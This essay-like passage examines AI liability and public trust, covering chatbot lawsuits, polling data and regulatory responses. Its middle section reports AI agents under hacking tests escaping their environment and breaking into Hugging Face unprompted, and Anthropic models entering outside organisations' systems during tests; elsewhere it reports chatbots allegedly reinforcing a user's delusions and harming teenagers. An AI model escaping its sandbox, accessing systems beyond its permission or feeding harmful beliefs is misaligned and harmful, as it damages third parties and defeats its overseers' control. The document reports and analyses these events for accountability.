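The main objection to the idea of a responsibility gap is that control, knowledge and alternatives don't disappear because several parties share them. Alexandra Frye argues this in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA. The company that deploys a system usually chooses its goals and safeguards and decides how closely to monitor it. It may be unable to predict a particular false answer, but it knows that chatbots invent things. Thompson made the same point about executives' responsibility for likely mistakes. Even if a harm was unforeseeable, Frye thinks the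 company has a duty to fix it quickly and compensate the victim.

Matthias's argument is about blame, but a legal system can require payment without blame. Employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes, even when they hired carefully. A gap in moral responsibility therefore leaves victims without compensation only if legislators and judges allow it.

Ryan and colleagues discuss the philosopher Munch, who thinks a responsibility gap could be welcome because it spares individuals from unfair blame. They reject leaving the gap alone. If nobody has settled who was supposed to do what, the operator nearest the accident is more exposed to blame, and the organisation learns less from what went wrong.

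### What courts have done

Companies have denied responsibility in court on several grounds, with mixed results. The table lists four disputes and where each stood in early December 2026.

| Dispute | Main defence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger v. Air Canada | The chatbot was responsible for its own words | The airline lost in 2024 and had to pay |
| Tenants v. SafeRent | It only made a recommendation, and landlords decided | Settled in 2024 |
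| Families v. Character.AI and Google | The chatbot's words were protected speech; Google didn't run it | Settled in January 2026; Character.AI went bankrupt in October |
| Families v. OpenAI | The user misused ChatGPT, which is a service | Still in court |

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024, found negligent misrepresentation, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part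 of a company's website was accurate and another wasn't. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was simple because Air Canada ran the chatbot under its own name.

SafeRent sells scores that landlords use to screen tenants. Applicants who paid with housing vouchers, led by Mary Louis, a Black woman, alleged that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic people. SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision. In 2023 a federal judge let the main discrimination claims against the company proceed. In 2024 it settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated the score. Frye counts this among the cases in which courts held a business responsible, but the settlement was not a finding of liability, and the case never went to trial on whether a company is responsible for a recommendation that its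 customer follows.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI's app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. Google said Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had played no part in designing or managing its model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Character.AI argued that the chatbots' words were speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat those words as protected speech at that stage and let much of the case go ahead.

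Lawyers disagree about how far that ruling went. National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open when the case settled. The order, which decided only whether the claims could proceed, treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

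In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The families may have received substantial compensation, but nobody had to explain in open court what the company had known. In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. Google had paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that also brought it Character.AI's founders and dozens of the startup's staff (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against the company, so anyone harmed later has to compete with its other creditors for payment or try to hold a richer defendant liable.

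OpenAI hasn't settled the main group of cases against it. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. OpenAI responded that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It also cited its terms of use, which forbade minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. This defence will be harder to sustain if the families can prove that the company expected teenagers to ignore those terms.

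In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco grouped the Raine case with others in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review counted 12 coordinated cases in May. By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

In one case, ChatGPT user Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after the chatbot had allegedly fed his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal case, because whether ChatGPT caused her death and whether it caused his are separate questions, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. Because Soelberg was the user, OpenAI can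 hardly argue that Adams accepted its terms of use by chatting with ChatGPT.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No one had told them to. The incident is a good test of who answers for an AI accident because OpenAI ran the system itself, with no deployer or user to share the blame.

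Hugging Face announced on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had accessed internal data and some of its credentials. It didn't know whose AI it was. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after that announcement, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. The break-in had taken place between July 11 and 13, so OpenAI, the company responsible, took about a week to notice.

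Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the three hadn't noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Until Anthropic told them, those two could not have sued, complained or changed their passwords in response. Liability depends on someone discovering the harm and tracing it to its source, which in these two cases depended on the developer's honesty.

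OpenAI led the investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced a review under its Safety and Security Committee, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside assessment of how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

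The investigators had unusually good access, including more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would examine. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general account of the terms of the arrangement. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

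METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They admit that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

The report's limited scope may matter more than its redactions. METR studied what the agents did and why, but its scope did not include OpenAI's earlier incidents, internal investigation or plans to prevent a repeat. Readers can learn a lot about the agents' conduct, but not whether managers ignored warnings or who approved the test.

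By July, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. That month it urged AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations into the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Both companies bore costs from the break-in. Cameron's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put the cost of OpenAI's response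 in the millions, but added that OpenAI may have moved computing power from its research budget instead of spending extra.

### Who could make OpenAI answer

No American agency has the job of investigating AI accidents, but several authorities found ways to demand answers with laws written for other purposes.

| Authority | What it did in 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoenaed OpenAI in August | Consumer protection |
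| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October | Unfair and deceptive business practices |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation in September and sued in November | Public nuisance and unfair competition |

These agencies acted even though each could easily have left the job to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Alabama had already joined other states in a letter demanding that OpenAI stop the tests until it showed it could run them safely, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Publicity probably helped, and an obscure accident might have attracted less interest. Elected attorneys general also gain by acting visibly, and issuing a subpoena takes few resources.

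California's suit addresses the questions that METR's assessment left out. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it supervised its tests closely. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he called the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and one of 80 known incidents. If the case goes forward, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

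OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be true, but it is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

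The penalties may be modest. California wants a court to order safer testing and to fine OpenAI $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fine would be $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, but the order for safer testing would probably matter more than the fine.

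Criminal law fits the incident less well. The American computer-crime statute punishes intentional access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Cohen and colleagues argue that switching off safeguards on a skilled hacking model with a route to the internet could fall under the statute's provision on recklessly causing damage. But that provision still requires the access itself to be intentional, so a prosecutor would have to attribute the agents' intentions to the company or argue that launching them was enough. Cohen and colleagues cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988 without further direction from him. No court has applied the statute to an autonomous AI model. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that British law may have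 no offence for recklessly releasing a system capable of such harm.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson avoids "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and argues that nobody would hold a tool responsible for doing what someone told it to do, The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports. His reasoning works well for Air Canada's chatbot but less well here, because the agents did something nobody had told them to do. An escaped zoo tiger is a better comparison. The zoo can't shift the blame to the tiger, and a court can hold the zoo liable without knowing what the tiger was thinking.

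### Strict liability, insurance and safe harbours

Legal scholars and legislators have proposed changing what companies owe after a harm, and the main proposals affect a company's incentives differently. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $3 million a year and removes a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that would do $500 million in damage. It prevents an average of $5 million in harm a year, so it is worth buying. Whether the company would buy it depends partly on how much of the damage it would have to pay for.

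| Rule | What the company expects to lose each year by skipping the precaution | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can prove fault half the time | $2.5 million | No |
| Strict liability | $5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, but the company has only $100 million | $1 million | No |
| Strict liability with full compulsory insurance | About $5 million in higher premiums | Yes, if the insurer can check |
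| Safe harbour that doesn't require the precaution | Nothing | No |
| Safe harbour that does require it, with strict liability for others | $5 million | Yes |

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if no one can prove it was careless. Its main advantage for AI is that victims, who can't see a developer's internal workings, don't have to show which safeguard was missing. Law professor Gabriel Weil argued for it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He also proposed extra damages when an accident does limited harm but could easily have been a catastrophe, because after a real catastrophe the company may no longer exist, or there may be no court to make it pay. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of accident he described.

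The chief objection to strict liability is that it would also punish careful companies and discourage useful products. The maker of a medical chatbot that prevents a hundred injuries and causes one would have to pay for that injury without earning anything extra for those it prevented. Plaintiffs would also still have to prove what caused the harm, which is the hardest part of the suicide cases. And strict liability can do little about a company that can't pay, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests.

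Compulsory insurance addresses that last problem. Most countries require it of drivers so that a victim's compensation doesn't depend on the driver's savings. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more for unsafe practices, which gives another party a stake in safety and some power over it. But insurers need past losses to set a price, and AI has a short and rapidly changing record. Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly independent, while one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

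Some insurers have been moving to exclude harm caused by AI. In 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared clauses that insurers could use from January 2026 to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions. But Armilla, a start-up, began selling specialist policies through the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

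Even policies without an exclusion may leave coverage uncertain. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) raises the question of whether insurers will treat a break-in by an AI model as an ordinary cyber event, and the law firm Vorys advises companies to check for gaps in their cyber, professional and directors' cover. If the clinics' insurer has adopted an exclusion, the clinics would have to pay the $1.8 million themselves.

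A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it has met a stated standard. Supporters argue that companies will invest more in safety if they know in advance what is enough, and that clear rules help small firms that can't afford long lawsuits. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given a legal defence to developers certified by a state-approved private body.

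A company has no financial reason to exceed a safe harbour's standard, and officials or certifiers may take years to notice that the standard is out of date. A safe harbour based on the Illinois audits would protect a developer for following rules it had written itself.

A safe harbour can also shift a loss to someone else instead of reducing it. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, would have protected developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their AI with clients, if the developers published certain information about their models. Lummis reasoned that a trained professional who knows a tool's limits should decide when to rely on it. But a doctor with ten minutes per patient may not have time to check the tool's advice, and an injured patient would be left to sue her instead of the developer.

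## How much do the public, companies and governments trust one another?

By late 2026, most Americans had little trust in the companies that build AI. Audits, fines and lawsuits can substitute for that trust. Pollsters get different answers when they ask separately about AI systems, the companies that make them and the government that might regulate them. Someone can find a chatbot useful, think its maker greedy and doubt that Congress understands either. Researchers know much less about whether companies and governments trust each other.

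### Trust in AI systems

In a February 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist, 58 percent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, and 35 percent trusted it at least a fair amount. The question didn't specify what they were trusting AI to do. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults how often they could trust information that AI generates. Only 21 percent chose "most of the time" or "almost always", and 76 percent chose "sometimes" or "hardly ever", according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Chatbots do invent facts, so at least some of that 76 percent are reasonably cautious.

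Doubts about AI haven't stopped people from using it. In the same poll, the share who used it for research rose from 37 to 51 percent in less than a year, while trust barely changed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the 5,119 adults Pew Research Center surveyed in February said they used chatbots to get medical advice. If trust means a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues define it, a patient who changes her dose on a chatbot's advice trusts it, even if she tells a pollster she doesn't.

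People's trust in AI may not be well informed. Katherine Ognyanova and other researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026, and she concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge" (Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*).

### Trust in AI companies

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 73 percent of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The margin of error was 3 points. The question was about what companies have done, so someone who thought them well-meaning but careless could also have said yes.

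In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45 percent of adults surveyed between September 24 and 27 had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had "not so much", 21 percent had some, and 3 percent had a lot.

Americans trust scientists more than tech leaders. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33 percent had confidence in tech leaders in November, the lowest figure for any group in the survey. Pew's *Americans' confidence in scientists* (January 2026) reports that 77 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's best interests.

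It is less clear whether trust in the companies is falling. Pew asked people in 2024 and again in February 2026 how confident they were in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Both times, 59 percent had little or no confidence. Gallup (2026), which asked about businesses in general, found that Americans were less likely than in past years to trust them to use AI responsibly. Semafor put the latest figure at 27 percent. People may be losing trust in the employers and shops that use AI, while their opinion of the companies that make it stays about as low as before.

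Polls that name companies give mixed results. In May 2026, the consultancy Veleonis and a polling firm asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10 percent, while 59 percent chose none of them or weren't sure (Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026)). More voters viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably than favourably, by margins of 20 to 42 points. Yet that same month, Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands (Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026)).

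The likely explanation is that the Axios ranking relies on people who already know the company they are scoring, while Veleonis polled voters in general. In Pew's February survey, only 6 percent of American adults had used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A low score from the general public for a little-known company may therefore reflect views of AI in general more than anything the company has done. Veleonis also sells companies advice on public opinion, so it has some interest in finding that they need it.

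People seem to doubt AI companies' goodwill more than their ability. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) lists access to information and scientific research as the most positive things Americans associate with AI companies. But only 5 percent of the people in Quinnipiac's March poll thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development, and 47 percent thought the opposite. In Verasight's survey of 1,690 adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent believed that the regulations companies draft are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent believed they are mainly meant to protect the public.

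### Trust in government to regulate AI

In Pew's February survey, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", up from 62 percent in 2024.

The change was much larger within each party than overall. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives these shares of people with little or no confidence, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

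| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government, to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many people's answers probably reflected their views of the president. But Democrats also had a reason specific to AI to lose confidence, because the new administration opposed most regulation of it. A Fox News poll of 1,005 registered voters in January 2026 also shows the effect of partisanship. Overall, 36 percent of respondents were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, compared with 57 percent of those who supported Trump's MAGA movement (Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*).

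The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23 percent trusted Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither party. In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

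People can disapprove of a president and still trust the state. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part, complained that the government was letting companies do whatever they wanted. She objected to the president's refusal to regulate, and she may well trust a federal agency to do it.

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In an October 2026 University of Southern California poll of 2,980 Americans, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

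The word "independent" probably explains part of that 86 percent. The question doesn't specify who would write the standards or punish a company for ignoring them, so a person who distrusts Congress and a person who distrusts OpenAI can both say yes. Support is lower when people have to choose an institution. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose from a list the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, but with only 48 percent. A new federal agency got 33 percent, AI companies and an international organisation got 21 percent each, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. Navigator is a polling project that works mainly for progressives, but a 2025 Gallup survey also found a preference for outside experts, with 72 percent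 wanting independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

### How wording changes the result

Sampling error in these polls is about 3 points. A different question can move the result by 20 or more, as this table shows.

| Topic | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? Good: 55% (Reuters/Ipsos) | Which of four paces should AI companies choose? Slow down, or stop until someone can evaluate safety: 77% (Quinnipiac) |
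| Staying ahead | Is it important to stay ahead of China in AI? Yes: 69% (Quinnipiac) | Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead of the rest of the world? Staying ahead: 23% (Reuters/Ipsos) |
| Who has less trust | How confident are you that government will regulate AI "effectively" and companies develop it "responsibly"? Little or no confidence: government 67%, companies 59% (Pew) | Do you trust them to serve society's interest over data centres? Not at all: government 59%, big tech 71% (University of Southern California) |

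People could avoid taking a side more easily on the Reuters/Ipsos question about slowing down than on Quinnipiac's. Only 13 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be bad, and the remaining third weren't sure or didn't answer. Quinnipiac asked which option came closest to a person's view, which encourages a choice.

Answers about stopping AI depend just as much on wording, because a temporary, conditional halt is much easier to support than a permanent one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Very few of the 2,051 adults CBS News and YouGov had polled a week earlier thought AI should stop completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.

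Politicians on either side of the debate over AI rivalry can cite a poll. Most Americans want their country to stay ahead of China, but most would also put safety first if forced to choose. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that Quinnipiac's results don't show how people rank the two. Reuters/Ipsos did ask people to choose between safety and leadership, but its question was about the whole world rather than China, and naming China might have alarmed people more.

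The last row compares two kinds of trust, since "effectively" is mostly about ability and "responsibly" is mostly about goodwill and integrity. Many people might expect a company to be competent but selfish and a government to be unselfish but incompetent. The University of Southern California asked about the same quality in both, their willingness to serve society, and companies did worse. But it asked about data centres, which raise electricity bills and annoy neighbours, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

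How much trust people report depends partly on how a survey names the institution. In spring 2025, 44 percent of Americans trusted their *country* to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not (Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025)). In the 2024 and 2026 surveys, well over 60 percent lacked confidence in the US *government*. The phrase "your country" may make people think of something larger and more likeable than the politicians in office. That is more likely than trust rising sharply for a few months and then collapsing, although the two sets of questions also offered different answer choices.

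Some people have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that her team often offers "not sure" as an answer and that up to about a fifth of people choose it. When Pew asked about the speed of AI in February, 16 percent weren't sure and 19 percent thought the pace was about right. In September, AP-NORC reported almost no undecided people, and 27 percent thought the pace was about right. The share who thought it was too fast was nearly identical in the two polls, at 63 and 64 percent, so that finding looks reliable.

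### Other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most think its effect on society is mixed, but 35 percent call it negative and 10 percent positive. Gallup surveyed 37 countries in 2026 and found more optimism than concern overall, but high levels of worry in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). A 2025 study of 47 countries by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that the US trailed countries such as the United Arab Emirates in trusting and accepting AI (The National, 2026). In that study, 39 percent of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57 percent in emerging ones.

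Public worry about AI doesn't always come with distrust of those who regulate it. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 40 percent of people in rich countries were more concerned than excited about AI, against 31 percent in middle-income ones. But *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that about two thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, all rich countries, trusted their own country to regulate AI. The median across 25 countries was 55 percent, with 89 percent in India and 22 percent in Greece.

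According to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. This was the lowest share of any country surveyed, and the average was 54 percent.

Pew has also asked people about foreign regulators. In 2025, a median of 53 percent across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the US and 27 percent trusted China. In 2026 the medians were 34 percent for the EU, 35 percent for the US and 43 percent for China (Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026)). The difference between the two years isn't a trend, because the second survey covered 12 different countries. Most of them were middle-income, including Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Peru, and people in such countries tend to view China more favourably.

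### Does trust in AI follow trust in institutions?

People's trust in a government to regulate AI mostly follows their general opinion of that government. In Peru, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, against 26 percent of those with an unfavourable view, and Pew found the same pattern in every country it surveyed. Few Peruvians can know much about Chinese AI rules, so their answers presumably reflect their opinion of China in general. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of a governing party were more likely to trust their country on AI in most of the countries they studied. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats in the United States swapped positions as the more trusting party.

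In its 2025 Trust Barometer, an annual survey, the public relations firm Edelman found that 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. China also ranked far above the United States for combined trust in government, business, the media and charities. The comparison needs some caution, because people in a country that punishes dissent may hesitate to tell a stranger that they distrust the authorities.

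People who were excited about AI also trusted regulators more, including foreign ones. In Greece, 62 percent of those mainly excited trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 30 percent of those mainly concerned. Excitement may make people less demanding of regulators, or trusting people may be more positive about both AI and its regulators. Each survey was taken at a single point in time, so they can't separate these explanations. A general loss of faith in institutions also doesn't explain why Americans rate tech leaders so far below scientists, so some of the distrust is about the industry itself.

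### People inside the industry

AI experts know far more about the companies than the public does, but they aren't much more trusting. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to 1,013 AI experts in the United States, and 55 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59 percent of the public. Fifty-three percent of the experts and 62 percent of the public had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

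In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers put most trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field, and both predate the Hugging Face break-in.

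Resignations are more recent but harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton resigned from Anthropic in 2026. The Straits Times reported, without naming him, that an Anthropic researcher quit publicly in September because he feared that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, echoed the warning and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

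Hubinger gave his warning as an employee, so two people can agree about the danger but disagree about whether to stay, perhaps because one thinks he can make the company safer from inside. A researcher who resigns over the danger of AI does not necessarily trust his employer less than its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself promised to slow the development of the most advanced models. A count of resignations would miss people who leave quietly, and those who stay may have large shareholdings that discourage them from criticising the company.

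On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which had helped assess the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

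Both accounts could be partly true. A company has legitimate reasons to control who sends its secrets outside, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to keep an outside evaluator informed. The public can't judge the case because it doesn't know what the researchers shared, what they had permission to share, or whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety. California's protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers wouldn't obviously apply, since it covers reports to the authorities and METR is a private organisation.

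Whoever is right, the dismissals may make the next evaluator's work harder. Evaluators who work on a company's premises, as METR's staff did, learn a good deal from employees who tell them which records to ask for. After October, some employees may decide that talking to evaluators isn't worth the risk.

### Trust that hardly anyone has measured

No survey comparable to the public polls measures how much regulators and AI companies trust each other, or how much rival companies trust one another. Their behaviour gives some clues, but most of these have more than one possible explanation.

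On September 29, 2026, Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments of their models, in place of new federal rules. His administration may have made the deal because it trusted the companies, disliked regulation, or worried mainly about China. Three months earlier, it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and some officials have suspected the companies' motives in asking for a slowdown. Similarly, a developer that redacts parts of its audit report may expect the government to leak them, or may have something to hide.

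The most useful measure of trust among competitors would be how likely each developer thinks its rivals are to hold back. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. Nobody outside these companies knows whether their executives would put that probability at 20 percent or 65 percent. At 65 percent, a modest inspection scheme might be enough to bring about restraint, but at 20 percent it would probably take much more.

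Researchers could anonymously ask staff at each leading developer, every few months, how likely each named rival would be to keep an agreement that inspectors could check. They could similarly ask officials and company compliance staff separate questions about each other's ability, goodwill and integrity. The samples would be small, since only a handful of companies and agencies matter, and some answers would be strategic, since an executive who wants to keep racing has a reason to say he doesn't trust competitors.

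## Does low trust prevent action or provoke it?

Low trust could prevent action on AI risks, because each party expects the others to cheat, mislead it or fail. It could also provoke action, because people who distrust AI companies may demand rules for them.

### How distrust could block action

A developer that doesn't trust its rivals to hold back will race, even if it would prefer that everyone held back, as in the assurance game.

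Legislators know much less about AI than developers do, so they depend partly on developers' warnings. But a company may gain from the rules it asks for, for example if smaller rivals would find them harder to follow. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new kind of model is seriously dangerous. If it is, a company will warn her 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, the company will still warn her 60 percent of the time, because the rules would hurt its competitors. The warning should raise her estimate only to 39 percent. If the company had nothing to gain and gave false warnings only 5 percent of the time, the warning should raise it to 89 percent. A sensible legislator who distrusts companies will therefore give less weight even to their true warnings.

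Citizens who doubt that any regulator will do its job have little reason to campaign for one, so legislators who ignore the dangers of AI lose few votes.

### How distrust could drive action

The opposite argument is that low trust provokes action. Someone who suspects that companies will harm her to make money can't inspect them herself, so she wants somebody with power over them to do it. If enough voters agree, politicians gain by passing rules.

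Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, found that countries with more distrust tend to have more regulation, which fits this argument. They measured distrust by the share of people who told the World Values Survey, an international poll, that one must be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of steps it took to open a business legally. Across 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation. Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries typically had low trust and many steps. Regulation also tended to be heavier where people had less trust in companies or in civil servants. The pattern did not hold among poor countries alone, partly because some formerly communist countries combined high distrust with light regulation.

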